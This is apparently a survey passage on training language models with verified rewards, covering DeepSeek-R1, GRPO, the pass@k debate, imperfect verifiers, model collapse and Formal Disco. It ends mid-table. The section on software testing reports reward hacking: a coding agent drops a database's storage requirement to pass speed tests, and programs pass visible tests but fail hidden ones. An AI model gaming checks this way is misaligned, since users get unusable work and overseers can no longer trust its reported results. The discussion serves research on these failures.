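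OpenAI has published a collection of its model's mathematical manuscripts with Lean versions, and *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) lists the collection among its sources. Anyone can use a Lean version to confirm that a proof is correct, but not to find out what the model trained on. OpenAI may not have used Lean in training, since a model can write a proof in ordinary language and translate it afterwards. Like other major general-purpose models, OpenAI's probably had some reinforcement learning on checkable problems, but that doesn't establish that this training led to the proofs or that the model needed it to find them.

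## DeepSeek-R1 and the dispute over what verified training adds

Companies seldom publish how they train their strongest general-purpose models. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so in January 2025 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an initial model, R1-Zero, which improved through reinforcement learning on its own verified answers, and a more polished successor, R1. The researchers then trained six smaller models on R1's filtered answers, so their results allow a comparison between a model learning from its own verified attempts and one copying a stronger model. R1 set off an argument, still unsettled in late 2026, over whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

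### Training R1-Zero

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate, but used a short template to instruct it to write its reasoning before its answer. The reward gave equal weight to correctness and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. To check correctness, a program compared mathematical answers with a key and ran code on test cases.

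DeepSeek did not use a judging model for these tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training. It also left out mathematical proofs, because proofs written in ordinary language are hard to check automatically.

During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers. Its single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human contestants. With a majority vote over 16 answers per problem, accuracy reached 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer, and the model increasingly rechecked its work and tried alternative approaches.

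DeepSeek had not taught R1-Zero these habits, but its pretraining data may have contained examples of them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They therefore repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its own developers had trained to follow instructions. A large gain evidently doesn't require exposure to other reasoning models.

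### The group-relative update

DeepSeek's training method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score, its advantage, that depends on how the rest of the group did:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is the answer's own reward. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly, and the model's four attempts give 24, 18, 20 and 12. Only 24 is right. Leaving aside the formatting reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answer more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

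If three of the four attempts had been right, each right answer would get an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so an unusual result changes the model more than a common one. If all four had been right or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

The full objective limits how far the model can move on the strength of one batch. For each answer it uses

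min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, training stops rewarding a right answer once it has become 20% more probable. A small penalty also keeps the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

In STaR, wrong attempts contributed nothing. Here they push the model away from what it wrote, as long as some other attempt at the question succeeded. On hard questions that condition often fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group of G independent attempts contains both a success and a failure as

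1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

where p is the model's success rate on the question. DeepSeek used groups of 16. A question that the model solves 1% of the time produces a useful group about 15% of the time, and one that it solves 0.1% of the time does so only 1.6% of the time.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 in stages to fix this:

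1. R1-Zero answered thousands of questions several times. DeepSeek kept readable answers with correct results, and had people and another model rewrite them in a more conversational style.
2. A model trained on these examples went through reinforcement learning with the same automatic checks, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. The resulting model answered a large set of reasoning questions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, many of them reused from an earlier model's training.
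4. After training on this combined set, the model had a final stage of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as rated by judging models.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, only slightly higher than R1-Zero. The score had dropped to 59.0% after the first stage, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.0%. The later stages mainly improved R1 as an assistant. On a test of open-ended requests, R1-Zero scored 53.6 and R1 scored 92.3.

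DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to train the six smaller models. About three-quarters of them are verified data, kept only if the final answer was right, though for some questions the verifier was a language model that compared the answer with a reference solution. Because the examples also come from a much stronger teacher, the smaller models learn R1's way of reasoning, with most of its wrong answers already removed.

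### Copying R1 compared with direct reinforcement learning

Guo and colleagues tested both routes on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions. The other trained on R1's examples, with no reinforcement learning of its own. Single-attempt scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
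|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on R1's answers | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Training on R1's answers produced the best scores on every test. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way reached 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a far larger general-purpose model. The comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, which had to exist first to supply the answers.

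None of the six students matched R1 on these tests. R1-Zero, however, far exceeded its own earlier version in single-attempt accuracy. The dispute is mostly about whether it could also solve problems that DeepSeek-V3-Base would fail even with many attempts.

### Base models catch up at large k

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR, giving both many attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model on six benchmarks ranging from school problems to AIME. They also tested programming models and a model that solves mathematical problems from images.

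The results were similar throughout. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Two models known for strong AIME results started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

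An invented example shows how two such curves can cross. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. The base model solves each easy problem in 40% of attempts and each hard one in 2%. Training raises the first figure to 80% but lowers the second to 0.2%. The share of all problems solved at least once is then:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
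| 1 | 21.0% | 40.1% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 56.6% | 50.8% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 56.0% |
| 1,024 | 100.0% | 93.6% |

The trained model does almost twice as well with one attempt but does worse with five or more. It still solves most of the hard problems when given 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of problems it can solve. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The trained model's answers also had fairly low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model gave them fairly high probability, though this test covered only two problems. Neither changing the reinforcement learning algorithm nor sampling more varied answers from the trained model made much difference.

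A model distilled from R1, by contrast, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. R1's answers evidently contained reasoning that was new to the student. This result doesn't show whether that reasoning was new to R1 when R1 learned to use it through reinforcement learning.

These experiments suggest that RLVR improves single-attempt accuracy but doesn't let a student solve problems its earlier version couldn't. More recent work has found the same crossing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training Qwen3-14B, reports that single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. The drop is thin support for such a general claim, since on a 30-problem test like AIME it would be one problem, from 20 solved to 19. *RLVR Sharpens the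 Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after finding that training changed which answers models gave but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can get a problem right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but a base model that writes 1,024 varied and careless solutions has many chances to reach the right answer.

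Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. An attempt counts only if both the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning and one of the two strong AIME models in the earlier study. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

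Wen and colleagues give a short proof of why reasoning improves even though the reward covers only the answer. The proof assumes that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 40% of its attempts, and sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning does so 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.54. In a large group, sound attempts have an average advantage of +0.72 and unsound ones −0.48, so training favours sound reasoning without checking it. Unsound attempts that reach the right answer are still rewarded, however. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, even when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, a substantial fraction of its solutions contained faulty reasoning.

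If the stricter measure is accurate, the trained model can soundly solve some problems that its base model fails to solve soundly in 1,024 attempts. This is real but limited evidence that a student can do what its earlier version could not. The benefit was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva. The evidence also depends on an 8-billion-parameter model that judged all the solutions. Wen and colleagues list this as a limitation, and they reduced the risk of error by having the model judge each solution several times and checking some of its verdicts by hand.

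Hand checks by Yue and colleagues suggest that lucky guesses don't explain all of the base model's advantage. Among the hardest AIME 2024 problems that the base model solved, five of the six they could classify had at least one sound solution. The figure for the trained model was four of six, and samples this small can't settle much.

### Solutions kept, gained and lost

A model's average pass@k can fall even when it has learned to solve new problems, for example if it solves five new ones but can no longer solve eight others. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted such gains and losses question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*.

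*The Invisible Leash?* mainly tested ProRL, the chip company Nvidia's method for running reinforcement learning much longer than usual. Long training normally makes a model's answers increasingly similar, which ProRL counters partly by resetting the reference copy periodically. ProRL's developers had reported that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. Four of them also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, so the test was not hostile to ProRL.

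Both models attempted 3,404 questions, mostly with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. The base model was a 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1. Compared with it, the second version of the ProRL model

- kept 2,388 questions that the base model could solve,
- gained 48,
- lost 175, and
- failed 793 that the base model also failed.

Chance accounts for some of this turnover. If a model solves a question once in every 1,000 attempts on average, it has about a 37% chance of failing 1,000 attempts in a row, so the question may look gained or lost when the model's chance of solving it has not changed. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and losses were 3.6 times as common as gains.

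The gains in reliability were often large. On a hard puzzle about colouring networks, an earlier ProRL model answered 96% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, though both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the base model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%. In three other puzzle tasks, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. Of the 48 gained questions, only nine were in mathematics.

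ProRL therefore offers some support for both sides. The trained model solved a few questions that its earlier version had failed thousands of times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also describes ProRL's own results as mixed, with lasting expansion of what the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, and plateaus on others.

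Wu and colleagues also compared RLVR with ordinary training on solutions, using the same base model and dataset. On Minerva, the RLVR model scored 40.8% with one attempt, against 36.0% for the model trained on solutions, but with 256 attempts the model trained on solutions led 66.9% to 55.2%. Like the distilled student of R1, it had gained a wider range of solutions but produced each one less reliably.

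### Why new abilities might not show up in the average

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. For a problem with success rate p, pass@256 is 1 − (1 − p)^256. Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% increases pass@256 from 22.6% to 40.1%. Raising p from 12.5% to 90% has no visible effect, because pass@256 was already practically 100%.

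RLVR mostly works on problems of the second kind. One success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of about one in eight. Training on such a problem can make the model more reliable but can't noticeably raise pass@256. It also makes the model's answers more alike, so the model can lose rare solutions to other problems. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of competition problems. On two harder benchmarks, average single-attempt accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth epoch and the last, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

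They then followed individual problems. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but their set-up gives a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, so the model can apparently still learn to avoid what it has already tried.

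This supports the claim that a student can learn, using only its own attempts and a verifier, to solve problems its earlier version failed in all 256 attempts. It also suggests that much of the loss comes from training too long on problems that are already solved.

### Help from a teacher on the hardest problems

Cai and colleagues took a different approach to problems that a model always fails. In each of three rounds, they

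1. gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones at the edge of its ability,
2. trained it on 20 to 43 solutions to such problems, written by a teacher model, and
3. ran ordinary GRPO on a selection of problems matched to its current level.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the new method solved 226 of them. It failed to solve 38 that the base models had solved, but its balance of gains and losses is far better than ProRL's.

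These gains don't come from verified data alone, because every round includes a small amount of copying from the teacher's solutions. Those solutions may have shown the models methods that they would never have found, which reinforcement learning then made reliable. Nobody can say how much each part contributed, because there was no version with the teacher's solutions but no reinforcement learning, or with the matched problems but no teacher. The method also didn't always beat ordinary RLVR, which had a higher pass@256 for Qwen3-8B on two of the three benchmarks.

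The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models was an 8-billion-parameter student of a later version of R1. It scores 86% on AIME 2024 in ordinary use, but its starting scores in this experiment were 0% with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. Perhaps the test cut its long answers short, in which case part of that model's improvement could come from learning to finish within the limit.

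### When training widens ability and when it narrows it

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that what verified training adds depends on what the model has already learned. It compared two ways of training from the same partly trained model. When reinforcement learning followed training on worked solutions to the same questions, it mostly improved single-attempt accuracy (pass@1). When it came directly after pretraining, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32, the share of questions solved at least once in 32 attempts. This is probably because a model that has already seen the solutions has less left to discover through reinforcement learning.

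Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, studied the question with a network small enough to control completely. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits, some common in the data and others rare, then applied GRPO with a reward for naming the digit correctly. This reduced the range of images the network could get right, but the range did not shrink when they started from an untrained network. Training on the rare digits widened the range at first, but after prolonged training the network began to forget the common ones.

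Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that training language models on a mixture of easy and hard problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did the most to extend what a model could solve, at the risk of making it forget how to solve easier ones. This would explain why ProRL's gains were mostly outside mathematics. A model has little to forget about an unfamiliar type of puzzle, so new solutions raise the total number it can solve. The base models had already practised mathematics heavily, so forgetting can cancel the gains there.

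### What pass@k at large k can establish

Part of the disagreement is about the measure, because no number of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that after 256 failed independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level, and at that rate the model would almost certainly succeed within 1,024 attempts. The useful question is whether a solution has become findable at a cost someone would pay.

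How much that loss matters depends on whether a verifier is available when the model is in use. For a chatbot user, who usually has none, the trained model is better. With a proof checker or a good test suite, many attempts are practical, and a base model with a wider range may be more useful. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes this argument about problems that a model rarely solves, where repeated attempts help most and where the model tends to lose its ability to find a solution during training. It recommends that developers report how many problems a model could solve before training but not after, along with the final score.

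None of these experiments can show a student surpassing every person whose work went into its data, because people had already solved every problem to write the answer keys. Most also used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and size may affect the results. In DeepSeek's early trials, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME results of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and it produced substantial gains only in models with 32 billion or more. R1 solves 90.0% of the AIME 2024 problems within 64 attempts. Running DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same problems with the same number of attempts would be a fairer test of what reinforcement learning added to R1 than any experiment on a small model.

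## Tests, simulators and model judges as imperfect verifiers

An answer key seldom accepts a wrong final answer, and Lean seldom accepts a wrong proof, but most of the work people want from AI has no check this strict. Developers who want verified data for software, robotics or legal advice have to use test suites, simulators and judging models, all of which accept some bad answers. The harm from these false positives depends on how often the teacher succeeds.

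### False positives on hard problems

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, a teacher that succeeds 20% of the time writes 200 right answers and 800 wrong ones. The verifier keeps all 200 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so 83% of the training data is correct. A teacher that succeeds 1% of the time writes 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones. The same verifier keeps all 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so only 17% of the data is correct.

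If p is the teacher's success rate and f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the correct share of the filtered data is

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

| Teacher's success rate | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

About half the data is correct when f equals the success rate. The filter works worst on the problems in the bottom rows, which are the ones a student would have to learn to solve what its teacher can't. An overall accuracy figure can hide this. If nine-tenths of the problems have a 20% success rate and the rest have a 1% rate, the verifier with f at 5% produces data that is 82% correct overall, even though most of the accepted answers to the hard problems are wrong.

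Making more attempts doesn't help, because right and wrong answers accumulate in the same proportion. A second verifier helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two independent checks that each accept 5% of wrong answers together accept 0.25%. If 1% of attempts are correct, adding the second check raises the correct share of accepted answers from 17% to 80%. If both checks accept the same wrong answers, the second adds nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that three model judges trained on similar data may reduce random error but do little about a behaviour that all three reward.

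The formula incorrectly treats all wrong answers as equally harmful. A student can still learn the right answer if it recurs while the wrong ones vary, as in the chess models. But false positives from one flaw in a verifier probably resemble one another, since they all share the feature that got them accepted.

### Model collapse and how filtering prevents it

Model collapse, the decline that comes from training on generated data, has no agreed formal definition. Feng and colleagues say a student has collapsed if it performs worse than the model that generated its data. They studied how good a verifier has to be to prevent this.

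Their theory covers a simple task, sorting points into two classes, with unlimited data and a verifier that judges each example independently. Let e be the share of the teacher's labels that are wrong, a the share of right labels that the verifier accepts, and f, as before, the share of wrong ones it accepts. The student becomes perfectly accurate if e is below

e* = 1 / (1 + f/a)

and gets every case wrong if e is above it. The threshold is simply the point at which wrong labels start to outnumber right ones in the filtered data. Without a filter, a and f are both 1 and the threshold is 50%. With the verifier from the example above it is about 95%, so a teacher that is right 5% of the time is just good enough and one that is right 1% of the time is not.

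The change is less abrupt in real training. In the eigenvalue experiment, students trained on unfiltered answers did worse than their teacher even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the teacher had trained on. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Feng and colleagues then weakened the verifier by having it accept a fixed share of the wrong answers at random. The student began to beat its teacher when e* reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts just over half of the wrong answers. Only about a third of that training data was correct, compared with a fifth of the teacher's answers.

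This is encouraging for average accuracy, but the wrong answers got through at random. A verifier that consistently accepts the same kinds of wrong answer could do more harm at the same value of f.

The second experiment had no exact notion of a correct answer. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on an eighth of a collection of news articles with professionally written summaries. The model then summarised all the articles, and the researchers kept some of its summaries for training. They compared three ways to choose:

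- by word overlap with the professional summary, which served as a near-perfect verifier,
- by how probable each summary was according to Llama-3, a newer model that wrote better summaries, and
- by how probable each summary was according to the Llama-2 model that wrote it.

A student trained on the eighth of Llama-2's summaries that scored best on word overlap beat even a model trained on all the professional summaries. Llama-3's choices were about as useful as random ones, while Llama-2's own choices produced a student better than its teacher, so a model that writes better is not always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 chose examples that were easy to learn from, and that Llama-3's judgements were less closely related to what Llama-2 had written. The student also saw articles that its teacher had not trained on, so self-selection was not the only source of new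 information.

### Where repeated rounds end up

A filter that helps once may not keep helping. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier filters it, and the model retrains on what is left. The analysis uses linear regression, which estimates the numbers in a formula from noisy examples, such as the price per square metre from floor areas and prices.

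Their verifier uses a possibly inaccurate estimate of the true numbers and accepts any example close enough to what that estimate predicts. Its bias is the distance between the estimate and the truth. The theory assumes that the truth lies within the verifier's tolerance.

After one round, the student's expected squared error has three parts:

error = noise from generating the data + variation left after filtering + (bias introduced by filtering)².

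A large synthetic dataset makes the first part negligible. Filtering reduces the second by discarding examples that reflect accidents in the original data, but it adds the third. One round therefore helps when the original model is unreliable because it had little real data, the verifier is roughly right, and enough examples pass. If the verifier is far off, it makes the model worse.

Over many rounds, the influence of the original data fades and the verifier's takes over. Let D(k) be the average squared distance between the student's estimate after k rounds and the verifier's estimate. Yi and colleagues prove that for a suitably designed loop

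D(k) ≤ ρ^(2k) D(0) + sampling noise,

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise disappears too, and the student converges on the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

Suppose flats cost €3,200 per square metre, the first model estimates €3,300, and the verifier estimates €3,000. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each round closes a fifth of the gap between the student and the verifier. The student's estimates are then €3,240, €3,192, €3,154, €3,123 and €3,098. Its error falls from €100 to €8 in two rounds, then rises to €102 by the fifth and approaches €200 with further rounds. Whether a developer reports success or model collapse would therefore depend on how many rounds they run.

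If the verifier's estimate is exactly right, the student converges on the truth, though not in a single round even with unlimited data.

Yi and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model that generates images of handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The verifier was a second model trained to tell real images from generated ones, and each retraining used only the tenth of generated images for each digit that it rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, the model reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, quality fell sharply. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, progress stopped early or reversed.

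The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 real images, so the student was recovering information the verifier already had. The student far outperformed its earlier version but not the model trained on the full collection. In a 15-round news-summary experiment, a small language model also improved at first and then levelled off, even though its verifier compared every summary with one written by a person.

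### Why a stricter check can make a worse student

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, also study linear regression, but their verifier has perfect knowledge of the truth and accepts a generated answer if its error is at most δ. Because this verifier never misjudges an example, any remaining problems must come from which examples pass.

The teacher in this analysis generates an answer by adding random noise of typical size σ to its prediction. σ works roughly like temperature in a language model. Suppose the true answer is 12, the teacher predicts 10, and the verifier accepts answers within 1 of the truth. Without noise, the teacher always answers 10, the verifier always rejects it, and the student learns nothing about this question. If σ is 2, about a quarter of the answers fall between 11 and 13, and the verifier accepts them. Their average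 is about 11.8, so a student that trains on them moves most of the way to the truth.

A perfect verifier with a teacher that never varies its answers therefore keeps only the questions that the teacher already gets right. When the noise is smaller than δ and δ is smaller than the teacher's typical error, Sheen and Zhou show that the error inherited from the teacher stays about as large as before. When the noise is larger than δ and enough answers pass, retraining the whole model multiplies the inherited error by roughly

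(δ/σ)⁴.

When δ is half of σ, that is about a sixteenth, ignoring constant factors. Too much noise also hurts, because few answers pass and those that do vary more. Repeating the process shrinks the inherited error by a constant factor each round, but only if δ is small enough relative to σ, and only down to a floor that depends on how many examples each round generates. With a loose threshold, progress is slow no matter how many examples the teacher writes.

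A stricter threshold can also increase the student's error when training updates only some of the model's parameters, a common way to save computation. The frozen parameters keep their errors, which affect which examples pass. As the threshold tightens, the student's error first falls and then rises, because too few examples remain to average out the effect of the errors in the frozen parameters.

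Sheen and Zhou tested this on human ratings of how similar two sentences are in meaning. They trained a starting model on 2,048 rated pairs, then used it to generate 32,000 noisy ratings, which the verifier compared with human ones. A moderate threshold and a moderate amount of noise worked best, whether they retrained all of the model's parameters or half. The human ratings are also noisy, which may explain part of the result.

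Sampling more varied answers helps only if the verifier can separate the good ones from the bad. STaR checked answers against an answer key, which couldn't detect bad reasoning behind a right answer. This is probably why sampling at a higher temperature made its models worse.

### Software that passes its tests and doesn't work

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement that it store data. The result passed the tests but was unusable. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measurement.

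A program can pass a test suite without being correct, because the suite covers a limited number of cases. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this by giving coding agents one set of tests to work with and holding back another. One program passed 97% of the first set and none of the second. Another agent wrote a database engine for SQL, the standard language for querying databases, with separate code for each SQL feature. Each piece passed the tests for its feature, but real queries combine features, and the pieces couldn't work together. The engine scored 100% on the first set and 35% on the second.

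*SpecBench* doesn't count the SQL engine as deliberate cheating, but the distinction hardly matters for training data. A filter using the first set of tests would have kept the engine as a flawless example, and a student would have learned to build features that don't fit together. The held-back tests would have caught the problem, but they stop being an independent measure if developers use them to choose which programs the student learns from, because the student can then learn to pass them without doing the task.

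A scoring rule can be even easier to satisfy by accident. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a scorer that, for one day, rewarded recall, the share of relevant material an agent found. An agent could earn a perfect score by returning the entire code repository.

### Formal Disco and the risk of trivial specifications

Formal verification replaces tests with proof. A programmer writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do, and a verifier checks a proof that the program meets it for every possible input. This removes the problem of untested cases, but the specification might omit something the program should do.

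One of Lorica's examples is lean-zip, compression software written in Lean. It has a proof that compressing any file and then decompressing it gives back the original. This is essential, but a program that left every file unchanged would also meet the requirement. The developers therefore also measure performance, which the proof doesn't cover.

The risk is greater when a model writes the specification as well as the program. Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Disco*, built a system that does this on a large scale. Few people write formally verified programs, and the largest earlier public collection in Dafny, one of the languages they used, had fewer than 800 files. Formal Disco generated over 100,000 verified programs in Dafny and two other languages by dividing the work among three kinds of worker, all run by language models:

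1. An initiator reads the description of a random software project and some language documentation, then writes a small program with a specification and proof.
2. A fixer reads the error messages from the verifier and tries to repair programs that failed.
3. An extender adds something to a program that works, such as a new function.

At first, Claude models did the work, writing a valid new program in 11% to 23% of attempts, depending on the language. Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, then trained on their successes and replaced them. After five rounds of training on verified programs, including its own, it matched or outperformed Claude at all three tasks.

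That sounds like a student surpassing its teacher, but the student had some choice about how hard its tasks were. Poesia and colleagues point out that if acceptance by the verifier were the only goal, the workers could succeed by writing nothing but simple programs. Their remedy is to reward rarity. They measure four features of each program: how many logical annotations its functions contain, the size of its lemmas (auxiliary claims with their own proofs), the arrangement of its loops, and the length of its functions. If a share P of the programs has a particular value of a feature, a program with that value gets a rarity score of

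−log P.

With base-2 logarithms, a loop pattern found in half the programs scores 1, and one found in 1% of them scores 6.6. Each training round uses only the third of the successful examples that rank highest for rarity on at least one feature.

The programs did become more complex. In Dafny, the median length of a program's longest function or lemma rose from 13 lines in Claude's programs to 21 in the student's last round, and the longest overall grew from 95 lines to 154. But none of the four features measures whether a specification is worth proving, since a long function with an unusual loop can still have a specification that barely constrains its result.

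Tests on programs written by people are better evidence, because the student couldn't choose the specifications. Poesia and colleagues trained Qwen to restore missing annotations, without which the verifier can't complete a proof. On programs in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust code, its single-attempt success rate rose from 8.7% to 43%, level with Claude Opus 4.5. On Dafny programs, it needed 16 attempts to reach 40.4%, about what Claude managed in one. On writing proofs for lemmas, it rose from 4.5% to 25.5%, but Claude reached 61.6%. Claude reasoned in writing before it answered, which the student had not been trained to do, so better training might close some of the gap. The student improved a lot by training on the generated programs, but not enough to surpass its original teacher outside the tasks it had practised.

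The project descriptions also mattered, because a verifier can reject bad programs but doesn't supply topics for new ones. When Poesia and colleagues removed the descriptions, the model kept returning to textbook exercises such as stacks and search trees. In samples of the same size, the number of distinct words used to name things in the programs fell from 555 to 151. The share of attempts that produced a verified program also nearly halved.

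### A robot hand trained in simulation

The rules of Go determine the winner of every game exactly, but a physical simulator has to approximate friction, weight and the delay before a motor responds. A movement that relies on an error in these approximations succeeds in the simulator and fails in reality.

OpenAI measured this gap in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), using a robot hand that turns a block to a requested position. The control program learned entirely in simulation, by trial and error. The median number of successful turns in a row was 50 in simulation, where the researchers stopped counting at 50, and 13 on the real hand.

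Thirteen was a good result, because a version trained in a simulator with fixed physics managed a median of zero successful turns on the real hand. OpenAI had varied the simulator's physics from one run to the next, so a movement that worked only at one exact level of friction would usually fail. The varied simulators act somewhat like verifiers with independent errors, since a movement has to work in most of them to earn much reward. But they can't correct an error they all share, such as a physical effect that the simulator leaves out.

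### Autodata and the judging model

Open-ended questions may have no answer that can be checked by running code, simulation or proof. *Autodata*, from Meta (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model both to choose what a student model should practise and to grade its performance.

In the legal version, the model Kimi-K2.6 reads a court opinion or similar document and writes a question with a marking scheme. Two Qwen models attempt it, a weak one with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion. Kimi then marks the answers and decides whether the question would be useful for training the weak model. If not, it suggests a change and the cycle repeats, about five times on average for each accepted question.

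The first drafts were mostly too hard. The weak model averaged 16% on them and often scored zero on nearly every attempt, which leaves group-based reinforcement learning few differences between attempts to learn from. On the accepted questions, the model averaged 28% and its scores varied more between attempts. In a similar experiment with computer science papers, the first drafts were too easy, and the process made the questions harder.

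The weak model then trained by reinforcement learning on 2,800 accepted questions, with Kimi's marks as the reward. Its scores on a separate set of 500 legal questions were:

| Model | Marked by Kimi-K2.6 | Marked by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model, before training | 0.245 | 0.280 |
| Same model, trained on first-draft questions | 0.343 | 0.377 |
| Same model, trained on accepted questions | 0.393 | 0.441 |
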